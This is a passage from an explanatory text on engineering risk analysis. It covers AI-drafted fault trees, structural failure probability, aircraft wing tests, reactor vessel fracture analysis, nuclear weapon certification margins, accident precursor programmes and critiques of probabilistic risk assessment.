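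Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, add a stage for human review in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*. Their system extracts a structured list of functions, equipment and failure modes, which an analyst can correct, and then converts the list into a fault tree by fixed rules. They propose to score the draft tree by its cut sets, because two trees can look different but mean the same thing. Precision is the share of the draft's cut sets that also appear in a reference tree, and recall is the share of the reference tree's cut sets that appear in the draft. For each cut set without an exact match, they look for the closest one in the other tree, to help the analyst find what is missing or extra.

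These scores count every cut set equally, which can hide a serious error. The invented plant has six minimal cut sets, including the one for the shared cause. A draft that omitted only the shared cause would score 100% for precision and 83% for recall, but its top-event probability would be about sixteen times too low. Comparing the probabilities as well, as Kim and Kim did, would reveal this error. Neither comparison can reveal a failure that the experts overlooked when they drew the reference tree.

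As of July 2026, the Idaho group had not tested its system against experts' trees, and Yadav (2026), in *Generative AI Agentic Architecture for Nuclear Safety Analysis*, listed rigorous validation of fault trees as future work. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests a separate skill, using a finished tree to diagnose a malfunction. It contains 126 fault trees averaging 140 nodes each, and the best open model tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) argues against having a model generate the complete tree and proposes that a human analyst lead the work with the model as an assistant.

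## Calculating the strength of structures from physics

Wings and reactor pressure vessels fail too rarely for analysts to look up their failure rates, as they can for pumps and valves. A pressure vessel is the thick steel container around a reactor's core, and none has ever burst in a commercial power plant. Even if all of the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation counted as evidence, the rule of three would show only that a vessel bursts less than about once in 7,000 reactor-years.

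Redundancy does not protect against the failure of a wing or a reactor vessel either, because an aircraft has no spare wing and engineers do not design emergency cooling to cope with a burst vessel. Either failure is enough to cause an accident by itself, which makes it a minimal cut set in a fault tree, so its probability has to be extremely low. Engineers estimate that probability from the forces on the structure and the measured strength of its materials.

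### Comparing load with strength

Let S be the largest load a part meets in some period, such as a year of service, and let R be the load that would break it. The part fails if S is greater than R. Both quantities vary, because some years bring stronger gusts than others and some batches of metal are weaker than others. The simplest model assumes that load and strength are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The margin R − S then follows a bell curve too, and the probability of failure is the probability that the margin is below zero:

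P(failure) = Φ(−(μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²))

Here μR and μS are the average strength and load, and σR and σS are their standard deviations, which measure scatter. Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Suppose the average load is 100 and the average strength 150, which gives a margin of 50. If the standard deviation is 6 for the load and 8 for the strength, the combined scatter is √(36 + 64), or 10. The margin is five times the scatter, so the part fails with probability Φ(−5), about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If both standard deviations are a quarter larger, at 7.5 and 10, the combined scatter is 12.5. The margin is then only four times the scatter, and the failure probability rises to Φ(−4), about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Underestimating the scatter by this much would therefore understate the failure probability by a factor of about 110.

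That mistake is easy to make, because an engineer who estimates the standard deviation of a material's strength by breaking ten samples will typically be off by about a quarter. Reducing the typical error to 5% takes about 200 samples. An engineer who considers standard deviations of 10 and 12.5 equally likely should put the failure probability at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 12.5.

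Even with the right scatter, the result depends on the shape of the curve far from its centre. With scatters of 6 and 8, a failure is most likely to occur with the load and the strength both at about 118, which is three standard deviations above the average load and four below the average strength. Only about one part in 32,000 is that weak, so an engineer who has broken a few dozen samples has almost certainly never seen one. The engineer can locate the middle of the curve from the samples but has to rely on the formula for the bell curve for the rest.

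Other curves fit the middle nearly as well. The logistic distribution, for example, looks much like a bell curve but has thicker tails. If the margin followed it, with the same mean of 50 and scatter of 10, the failure probability would be about 10⁻⁴, roughly 400 times higher than with the bell curve. Without assuming any shape, an engineer can show from the mean and scatter only that the failure probability is at most 1 in 26.

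A small group of defective parts can also make the calculated failure probability far too low. Suppose one part in 10,000 leaves the factory with a bad joint that reduces its strength to 100, the same as the average load. Half of these parts would fail, which adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability of a part chosen at random, more than 170 times the original figure. Tests on a few dozen good samples would not reveal the defect.

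### Fixed margins for airframes

The one-in-a-billion requirement applies to an aircraft's equipment and systems. For the strength of the airframe, regulators generally require a fixed margin instead of a probability. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the limit load as the maximum load expected in service, and the ultimate load as 1.5 times the limit load. It requires the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The factor of 1.5 has to cover unexpectedly high loads, weak material and errors in the analysis together, and the rule does not specify how likely any of them is.

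Manufacturers must show that the structure is strong enough in each critical loading condition, meaning each combination of circumstances that puts some part of it under the greatest strain. Testing every condition would be impractical, so most of the evidence comes from calculation. *Proof of structure*, section 25.307 of the aviation regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows analysis alone only for kinds of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise, the manufacturer must test to loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to the required level.

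The basic intent of this rule has not changed since the early 1940s, according to the FAA's accompanying guidance, *Proof of Structure* (2014). Engineers now do the calculations with finite element models, which divide a structure into thousands of small pieces and calculate how each one stretches and bends while staying connected to its neighbours. The FAA accepts standard formulas for simple structures in which the path of the forces is clear. For the complex structures of modern aircraft, it considers finite element models reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

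The more a design differs from structures a manufacturer has already tested, the more new testing it needs. If a heavier version of an existing aircraft has thicker parts and larger fasteners but the same layout and materials, the old tests may be enough. Changing the spacing of a wing's ribs may require extensive changes to the model and then some new tests. A design with new materials, a new geometry or new load paths normally needs new tests up to the ultimate load. These requirements discourage manufacturers from using a model outside its tested range. Engineers used a model that way in 2003 when they assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia.

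The FAA also expects manufacturers to investigate any disagreement between a test and the analysis, even if the structure carried the full load. Manufacturers use the same model for all the loading conditions they never test, so an unexplained error in one condition casts doubt on its predictions for the others.

A manufacturer may instead rely on tests alone, for example when no reliable method of analysis exists. The tested specimen may then be stronger than average. To allow for this, the FAA suggests multiplying the test loads by 1.15 if a metal structure has only one path for the flight loads, so that nothing else can carry them when it breaks. The specimen then has to carry about 1.7 times the limit load.

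### Loading wings until they break

In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe upwards until they broke. The wings had already carried the limit load, and Airbus was working up to the ultimate load of 1.5 times that. AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal* reports that they failed at 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3% short of the requirement. By then the wingtips had risen more than 24 feet (7.3 metres). Both wings cracked between the engines at the same moment, which points to the design more than to one badly made part.

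AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that finite element calculations had estimated the wing's point of failure to within 3%. The test was therefore good evidence for the model, even though the wing missed its target. A 3% error matters only if the design has less than 3% strength to spare, and the article suggests that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error. Under the FAA's guidance, whether such a failure calls for further testing depends on how well the manufacturer understands it and whether the test can validate the analysis.

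A test like this is valuable because engineers can compare measurements from all over the structure with the model's predictions at each point. It would be almost worthless as outcome sampling, because by the zero-failure formula, one wing carrying the ultimate load shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of such wings would break under it. *Structural Response and Failure of a Full-Scale Stitched Graphite-Epoxy Wing* (Jegley, Bush and Lovejoy, 2001) describes a NASA test of a 41-foot carbon-fibre wing structure fitted with 466 strain gauges, sensors that record how much the material stretches or shortens.

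The structure carried 97% of its ultimate load. The model predicted its overall displacements to within 8%, and the strains also agreed well at most places. But the analysis did not adequately capture the failure, which ran through an access hole in the lower skin. A model can accurately predict how far a wing bends but still mispredict where it breaks, because bending depends on the stiffness of the whole structure, while breaking may depend on a few square inches of it.

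An earlier NASA test shows in detail how this can happen. *Correlation of Structural Analysis and Test Results* (Wang, Jegley and colleagues, 1996) describes a composite wing section about twelve feet long, designed for an ultimate load of 166,000 pounds. It broke at 154,000 pounds, 93% of that load. The model had predicted that the wide skin panels beyond an access door would not bulge much until close to the ultimate load, but they deformed strongly at about 130,000 pounds.

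Wang and colleagues then rebuilt the model with a finer mesh, increasing the number of grid points from 5,266 to 9,557. The calculated load at which the skin would buckle fell from 185,000 to 160,700 pounds, and the calculated strains in the panels now agreed with the gauges. At a joint further out, where the first model had given less than half the measured strain, the engineers had to shrink the mesh elements at one critical spot from 0.4 to 0.05 inches across.

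However, the wing section began to break at the end of a stiffener, where the team had deliberately struck the skin before the final test, and the bulging panels were not the cause. The model did not include the dent from the strike, which was about a hundredth of an inch deep and invisible to the eye. Further analysis indicated that the bulging had shifted little load to this spot. The bulging therefore revealed an error in the model, but correcting that error did not fully explain the failure.

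Boeing had a worse surprise with the 787, the first large airliner built mainly from carbon-fibre composites. In a test in May 2009, layers of the material separated where the wings join the body, at just above the limit load. Boeing's models had not predicted the damage, according to the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International. Boeing attributed it to manufacturing problems, but insiders blamed the design. Engineers reinforced 34 places along the joint, and the airframe carried the ultimate load in March 2010. Section 25.307 requires tests for new kinds of structure like the 787's.

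Engineers still break wings to check their models. In 2026 NASA tested a 15-foot model of a long, thin wing supported by a strut. NASA (2026) reports that the sensor readings confirmed its computer predictions and that the wing withstood the expected flight loads. The engineers then increased the load until the wing failed at about 127% of its design limit load, short of the 150% that an airliner's wing would have to reach.

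### Following a crack through a reactor vessel

The analysis of an airframe assumes a sound structure, and separate rules cover fatigue and damage. For reactor vessels and pipes, cracks are the main concern from the start. Probabilistic fracture mechanics calculates how likely a crack is to grow until the metal breaks, by comparing load with strength at the tip of the crack.

The load at the tip is the stress intensity K, which measures how strongly the crack concentrates the stress in the metal around it:

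K = Yσ√(πa)

In this formula σ is the stress in the surrounding metal, not a standard deviation, and a is the depth of the crack. Y depends on the shape of the crack and the part, and is about 1.12 for a long, shallow crack at the surface. The strength is the metal's fracture toughness, which laboratories measure by pulling cracked samples apart. The crack starts to run when K reaches the toughness, so the critical depth is

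a = (1/π) × (toughness / Yσ)²

If the stress is 200 megapascals and the toughness is 100 megapascals times the square root of a metre, the critical depth is about 63 millimetres. Halving the toughness divides the critical depth by four, to about 16 millimetres.

Neutrons from the core slowly make a reactor vessel's steel brittle. The most dangerous case is pressurised thermal shock, in which cold water enters a hot vessel that is still under high pressure. As the inner surface cools, it cannot shrink freely, so the stress there increases, and the cold also makes the steel less tough.

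To estimate the risk, a computer program simulates many vessels, each with flaws whose number, depth and position are drawn from probability distributions. Researchers derived these distributions partly by cutting up welds from vessels built for cancelled plants and measuring the flaws inside. The program then simulates how the cracks grow. Under repeated loading, a crack grows by roughly C(ΔK)ᵐ per cycle, where ΔK is the change in stress intensity during the cycle and C and m come from laboratory tests. For many steels m is about 3, so doubling the range of stress makes a crack grow eight times as fast. This growth is usually slight in a thick vessel wall, but it can determine whether a pipe fails, because corrosion can also deepen cracks in pipes.

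The program then simulates inspections. Each inspection has a probability of detecting a crack that increases with the crack's depth, and operators repair the cracks they find. Suppose one weld in 1,000 has a crack that will eventually break it, and each of two inspections misses such a crack 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, one weld in 100,000 will break. If the second inspection misses every crack that the first one missed, perhaps because the shape of the weld hides them from the ultrasound, one weld in 10,000 will break.

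Finally, the program simulates a thermal shock or another severe event in the vessel. It calculates the temperature and stress through the wall from minute to minute, draws a value for the steel's toughness, and checks whether K exceeds it at any of the remaining cracks. A crack that starts to run may stop in the warmer, tougher steel further from the inner surface, so the program also checks whether it would go all the way through the wall. The fraction of simulated vessels that break gives the probability of rupture in that event. The analyst multiplies this by the frequency of the event, which comes from event trees and fault trees, and adds up the results for all such events.

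In 2010 the NRC adopted a rule that uses these calculations to set limits on embrittlement. The limits are intended to keep the frequency of a crack through the vessel wall below about once in a million reactor-years. The operating record alone could support only a claim about 150 times weaker. Plant owners who want to use the rule must compare the flaws found in their own vessel with those assumed in the calculation, and must check the predicted embrittlement against test data. Many plants keep samples of the vessel's steel between the core and the wall, where neutrons damage them faster than the wall itself, so testing them shows operators how brittle the vessel will be years later.

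A crack in a pipe may go through the wall and leak for a long time before the pipe breaks, which gives operators time to notice the leak and shut the reactor down. NRC rules let designers leave out protection against some violent effects of a pipe break, such as the whipping of the broken ends, if analysis shows that a rupture is extremely unlikely. The standard analysis was meant for pipes without active corrosion cracking. In 2000, the operators of the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina found that this kind of cracking had caused a leak through a weld in a main cooling pipe. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research organisation, later developed a probabilistic program called xLPR that includes corrosion cracking.

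Both calculations depend heavily on rare, large flaws. Analysts can estimate how common small flaws are from a few dozen welds, but those welds may contain none deep enough to threaten a vessel. Analysts therefore have to extrapolate the measured distribution to greater depths, using what they know about welding, much as they use the bell curve to extrapolate from measurements of strength.

### Margin and uncertainty in nuclear weapons

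The United States stopped explosive tests of its nuclear weapons in 1992. Engineers can still fully test a warhead's electronics, but for the nuclear explosive they must rely on simulations, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and data from past tests. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, must report whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether explosive tests need to resume.

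In 2001 the laboratories began to use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis) set it out as a common framework for Livermore and Los Alamos. By 2006 the agency in charge of the weapons had endorsed QMU as its principal method for this task, according to a US Government Accountability Office review of how the agency was managing the method's introduction (GAO, 2006).

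QMU divides the explosion into a series of steps, called performance gates, that all have to work. For each gate, scientists estimate the threshold the weapon has to exceed and the value they expect it to reach. The margin M is the difference between the two, and the uncertainty U is how far the estimates could be off. If M is much larger than U, the scientists can be confident the weapon will pass the gate.

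Congress asked the US National Research Council to evaluate the method. The *Overview* of its 2009 report gives a simple example. A detonator needs 100 volts, and tests of many detonators show that this requirement varies by no more than 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15 volts, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 3.3.

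This ratio does not determine a failure probability. If 5 and 10 volts are absolute limits, the detonator always gets at least 140 volts and never needs more than 105, so it cannot fail for lack of voltage. If they describe bell curves, the formula for load and strength gives very different results depending on how many standard deviations they stand for:

| Meaning of the 5 and 10 volts | Probability of too little voltage |
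|---|---|
| Absolute limits | 0 |
| Two standard deviations | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One standard deviation | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* found that the laboratories had no generally accepted definition of whether uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two. For particular gates, they meant their estimates of uncertainty to cover the whole range of possible values. Because they recognised that these estimates were imprecise, they wanted the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) to be well above 1. Some observers objected that the distributions may have tails beyond any such range.

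The Council nevertheless judged QMU to be sound and valuable. It is especially useful for following a weapon as it ages. For example, designers can track how M/U falls as the gas in a warhead's gas bottle ages, and replace the bottle before the margin becomes too small. Comparisons over time also depend less on exactly how U is defined, as long as the laboratory keeps the same definition.

The Council mainly criticised how the laboratories estimated uncertainty. They had mostly relied on sensitivity analysis, which cannot reveal errors in the simulation itself. The Council described several such errors. The programs left out some physical processes, including some that scientists recognised as potentially important, and treated others crudely. Even the best supercomputers of the time could not run the most detailed physics at a fine enough resolution. Scientists also adjusted the programs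 to fit data from past explosions, so a good fit to those data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

The Council also used an example to distinguish chance variation from lack of knowledge. Suppose an analysis gives a device a 90% chance of working. If the devices vary and one in ten is faulty, using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. But the devices may be practically identical, with the 10% reflecting doubt about a property of the material they share. Then either all of them work or none do, and using a second device doesn't improve the odds. The Council wanted the laboratories to report these cases differently, because a 10% chance that the whole stockpile fails is a different problem from a stockpile in which 10% of the weapons are faulty.

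The hardest question was whether the laboratories could certify a new warhead without an explosive test. The government had proposed a new design, the reliable replacement warhead, partly because it feared that repeated repairs would gradually move the old warheads away from the designs that had been tested. The National Research Council's *Summary* concludes that certification is possible in principle if the new design is sufficiently "close" to tested ones. But the Council did not know how to use past experiments to judge a simulation's accuracy for a new design without relying heavily on experts, and it asked the laboratories to look for ways to measure closeness. Aircraft manufacturers face the same question under section 25.307, but if a new wing is too different from the old ones, they can build one and load it until it breaks.

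## Checking a risk model when the accident has never happened

Engineers can break a wing to test their model of it, but a power company cannot melt a reactor core to test its fault trees. To judge a calculated rate of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years, a reviewer has to check the model piece by piece and compare it with events that stopped short of an accident.

### Testing samples, then parts, then assemblies

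Aircraft engineers have a well-developed way of checking a model in pieces, especially for carbon-fibre composites, whose strength depends on how the factory processes them. *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* (2010), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA that matches the FAA's, describes this "building block" approach. Engineers first break small samples of the material, called coupons. They then test simple elements and details such as joints and cut-outs, then larger sub-components, and finally a whole component such as a wing.

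Most of the tests are at the lowest level, because coupons are cheap enough to break in the numbers needed to measure scatter, including the effects of heat and moisture. At higher levels, engineers test fewer specimens and mainly check whether their model predicts the local strains and the way each piece fails. If it does, the final test only has to check effects that appear in the complete structure, such as those of combined loads. If the model doesn't predict the strains and failures, EASA expects an overload in the final test, much as the FAA does when a manufacturer relies on tests alone.

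Testing in stages also makes errors easier to find. Two errors in a model of a whole wing can cancel out, but an error about a joint is likely to show up when engineers test the joint alone. But each test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. EASA warns that a badly bonded joint may pass a load test when new and then weaken over years of exposure to weather. It also notes that records of past damage may not include the worst impacts a structure could suffer.

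Nuclear regulators can make similar comparisons using service records. In a set of questions and answers about probabilistic risk assessment, the NRC reports that the failure rates of components in operation are generally consistent with the values in the risk models. This is weak evidence, because analysts took those values from operating experience. Comparing whole safety systems is a better check, because analysts calculated their failure probabilities with fault trees. The records and the models agreed reasonably well for four of the five types of system examined, and the fifth had too little data. This agreement supports the fault trees for single systems, but it is much weaker evidence about accidents in which several systems fail together.

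### Predicting a test before it happens

Engineers can adjust a model to fit a result they already know, so predicting a test in advance is a stronger check. *Pretest Round Robin Analysis of 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model*, by Hessheimer, Luk and colleagues, describes an unusually large exercise of this kind at Sandia. Engineers built a quarter-scale physical model of the containment building of Ohi 3, a Japanese reactor, to pressurize it far beyond its design pressure.

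Seventeen organisations from North America, Europe and Asia agreed to predict what would happen. They all received the same drawings and material data, but each chose its own methods. The organisers asked for predictions at 55 specified points on the model as the pressure rose, and for a best estimate of how it would fail and at what pressure. Sandia fitted the model with 1,506 sensors. According to *Results of Overpressurization Test of a 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model*, the limit state test, which took the model to its limit, was in September 2000. The engineers raised the pressure in steps and stopped when nitrogen was leaking out faster than they could replace it.

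With so many teams, a reviewer can see how much a prediction depends on the analyst's choices, which no team could learn from its own calculation. The 55 points also help distinguish a model that is right about the whole structure from one that got the failure pressure right by luck. Agreement among the teams is weaker evidence than it might seem, because almost half of them used the same computer program. The test also used gas at room temperature, whereas a real accident would fill the building with hot steam.

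How the test ended also matters, because a containment building is meant to keep radioactive material in and can fail by leaking without bursting. A team could predict the bursting pressure exactly and still be wrong about when the building would start to leak.

### Outside reviewers and changed assumptions

Independent reviewers can find a missing branch, a misused failure rate or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. They are less likely to find a failure that nobody in their field has recognised yet. In NUREG-1150, fifteen years after the *Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC listed kinds of failure that experience and further analysis had since revealed, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps and dependencies between systems that analysts had understood less well in 1975.

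Sensitivity analysis can show whether a disagreement among experts matters. For NUREG-1150, analysts had two sets of estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, one from Livermore and one from the power industry's research institute. They calculated the risk with each and reported the results separately. If a plant is acceptable under both, its regulator doesn't need to settle the dispute. But varying the assumptions cannot reveal what the model leaves out. The NRC says that published uncertainty ranges, which typically span a factor of ten or more, don't usually cover such omissions either.

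### Near misses as evidence

Analysts can check a risk model for omissions by studying precursors, which are real events in which some, but not all, of the steps to an accident occurred. In 1978 the committee that reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* recommended analysing such events with the study's methods. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and published the programme's first major report in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

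The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the programme works today. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, and Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports, recently between 100 and 200 a year, for events such as a loss of power from the grid, the failure of a safety system, or an emergency shutdown with complications. This screening removes about 85% of the reports. An analyst examines the rest and can dismiss some quickly, for example because a damaged pump would still have worked.

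For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of the plant to match what happened. If the event began with a disturbance such as a loss of grid power, the analyst treats the disturbance as certain and the broken equipment as failed. Everything else keeps its usual chance of failing, including equipment that worked during the event. The model then gives the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that an event like this one would damage the core.

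Suppose the invented plant from the section on fault trees loses normal cooling, the pump in train 1 fails to start, and train 2 cools the reactor without trouble. Core damage would have required train 2 to fail as well, which had a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³ if the trains fail independently. If 10% of train failures have a shared cause, the probability was about 10%, and the near miss was 25 times as serious.

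Often equipment breaks but no disturbance occurs while it is out of service. The analyst then calculates how much the outage increased the probability of core damage during that time. Suppose technicians at the invented plant find that somebody left train 1 switched off for 30 days. Normal cooling had about a 0.8% chance of failing in that period. With only one train available, emergency cooling would have failed with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³ instead of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the difference by 0.8% shows that the outage raised the probability of core damage by about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

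The analyst first calculates the risk assuming the crew repairs nothing, then considers what the crew could realistically have fixed in time. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³. The threshold can be higher for disturbances, to keep routine shutdowns off the list. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off grid power to one of its safety-related electrical buses. Analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 6 × 10⁻⁶, below the plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

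The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, 24 of which received further analysis, and lists ten precursors for the year. One was a relief valve at the South Texas plant that would not open from the control room. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) puts the resulting increase in core damage probability at 3 × 10⁻⁶. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC found no upward trend, though failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from 2002, when inspectors found corrosion in the reactor vessel's lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

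These figures come from the same kind of model that the precursors are supposed to check. If the model has no path from a certain fault to core damage, an analyst who just ran it would score the fault as harmless. It is therefore more useful to compare the event with the model before the calculation, and to change the model if it cannot represent what happened. The NRC reports that no new ways for components to fail turned up in the last ten years, which is mildly reassuring. But operators don't usually have to report the failure of a single train if others were available, and most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant.

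### What a clean record adds

The most direct check is to count accidents. An analyst can combine the count with the PRA's estimate by Bayesian updating, as with the two pump records earlier. Suppose a PRA gives a core damage rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the analyst expresses the uncertainty about it as a gamma distribution, a standard curve for rates that cannot be negative. The curve has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b, and its mean is a/b. After N accidents in T reactor-years, the new mean is

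(a + N) / (b + T)

The PRA therefore carries the same weight as a record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 5,000, the mean is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the curve puts 90% of the probability between about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁴, so the analyst is very unsure of the accident rate.

| Evidence | Calculation | Mean rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| PRA alone | 0.5 / 5,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
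| No accidents in 500 reactor-years | 0.5 / 5,500 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 3.5 / 20,000 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ |

One plant's operating record cannot validate its risk model. Five hundred years without an accident, several times longer than any plant will run, would lower the estimated accident rate by only 9%. A plant whose true rate was 10⁻³ per year, ten times the PRA's figure, would still have a 61% chance of running for 500 years without an accident.

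By 2011, the world's power reactors had accumulated roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation, enough to test some claims about reactors as a class. An illustrative record of three accidents in that time fits an average rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, but not one ten times higher or lower. At 10⁻⁴, the expected number of accidents is 1.5, and the chance of three or more is 19%. If the rate were 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 2,000. If it were 10⁻³, the chance of three or fewer would be about 1 in 5,000.

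An analyst who is too confident in the model will learn less from the record. With a = 5 and b = 50,000, the PRA's mean is still 10⁻⁴, but the same three accidents raise it only to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

### Predicted and actual core damage

Several authors estimated the real rate of core damage after the accident at Fukushima in 2011, and the NRC collected their results. Most of them divided a number of accidents by a number of reactor-years, but they disagreed about what to count:

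| Estimate | Reactors | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011) | All power reactors | 11, including early and experimental reactors | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran (2011) | Boiling-water reactors with two types of containment | 3, all at Fukushima | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran (2012) | All power reactors | 6, three of them at Fukushima | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser (2012) | All power reactors | 3, with Fukushima as one | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
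| Lelieveld and colleagues (2012) | All power reactors | 4, three of them at Fukushima | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gallucci (2012) | US inland sites; coastal sites worldwide | 6, combined with precursor probabilities | 1 × 10⁻⁴; 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

For comparison, recent PRA results that the NRC found for 61 American reactors ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with an average of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The table's estimates for all power reactors are 4 to 16 times higher than that average.

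Whether this gap could be chance depends heavily on how one counts Fukushima. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, one would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. If accidents were independent, the probability of six or more would be about 1 in 8,000. But three of Cochran's six were caused by the same tsunami. Counting Fukushima once leaves four, and the probability of at least four is 0.7%. For Kaiser's three, the corresponding probability is 4%. Counting Fukushima once is right for this test, but an estimate of how many cores will melt should include all three of its meltdowns.

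*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how Fukushima is counted, which implies a rate between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. It also uses a database of 99 nuclear incidents and concludes that those costing more than a billion dollars are about a hundred times more frequent than safety analyses imply. These costs include lost production and property damage, so this comparison differs from the one for core damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), using a larger database, reports that almost all statistical studies have found that probabilistic risk assessment greatly underestimates the risk of accidents.

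One possible reason, which *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out, is that the models treat initiating events as independent of the state of the plant's protections. An earthquake or flood can start an accident and disable the safeguards at the same time, and a model that misses this connection will give too low a rate.

The NRC rejects the global figures as a basis for regulation. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that all reactors are interchangeable, but they differ in design, location, operation and regulation. Calculated rates differ by more than a factor of ten among American plants alone. The division also assumes that plants never change, but operators modified many of them after Three Mile Island. The American record is only weak evidence against the American models. It contains one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At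 an average rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the expected number would be 0.19, and the chance of at least one would be 17%.

These are good reasons not to apply the global average to a particular plant, but they are a weaker defence of the models in general, because they also make the models harder to test. The NRC does accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their standard practices.

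### Downer's argument from aviation

Regulators approve each new type of airliner based on tests and calculations, and the fleet then flies enough hours to show whether the regulators were right. They usually have been, which seems to prove that engineers can predict extremely rare failures. But Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that this success has little to do with the tests and calculations.

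A test needs to resemble real use, which philosophers call the problem of relevance. Engineers can never list every feature of real use that matters, so they have to judge which ones to reproduce. To test whether a jet engine can withstand bird strikes, for example, they fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and they still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. These doubts matter little for most purposes, but they do matter for a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Models have the same weakness, because engineers have to decide which parts to treat as independent.

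This reasoning implies that nobody should be able to predict an airliner's reliability, and according to Downer, regulators don't really do so. They can assume that a new airliner will be about as reliable as earlier ones because it is only a slightly changed version of them. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used computerised flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. They also investigate every crash exhaustively, and because designs change so little, the lessons still apply to the next model. The FAA's rule that manufacturers may rely on analysis alone only where experience has shown it to be reliable fits this account well.

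Concorde was the exception, a radically new airliner, and the one-in-a-billion requirement originated in its certification. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and Downer concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. He cites an estimate that a passenger taking one flight a day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in ten million per flight. An aircraft that safe would have only a 0.5% chance of crashing within 50,000 flights, so Downer's conclusion is plausible, but we can't tell from a single accident how much worse Concorde was.

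Downer thinks reactors are more like Concorde than like an ordinary airliner. Only about 400 existed in 2011, of several fundamentally different types, and builders adapt even nominally identical plants to their sites. Reactor regulators therefore really do have to rely on tests and models, and he expects reactors to be less reliable than the calculations suggest. He wants governments to resume studying the consequences of a meltdown and to plan for one, instead of treating it as too unlikely to consider. Downer's *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to other technologies, including deep-sea drilling platforms.

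He also argues that if Chernobyl and Fukushima are irrelevant to American plants because the designs differ, as the NRC objects, then the accident-free years of other designs are irrelevant too. A regulator who accepts this argument is left with the record of one plant or a few similar ones, which is too short to test the model.

### How risk analysts reply

The NRC's questions and answers contain the main points of a reply to Downer, though they do not mention him. Regulators rarely need the exact rate of core damage. They more often need to know whether a proposed change would make a plant safer or more dangerous, so they run the same model with and without the change and subtract one result from the other. Omitting an accident from the model doesn't affect this difference unless the change makes that accident more or less likely.

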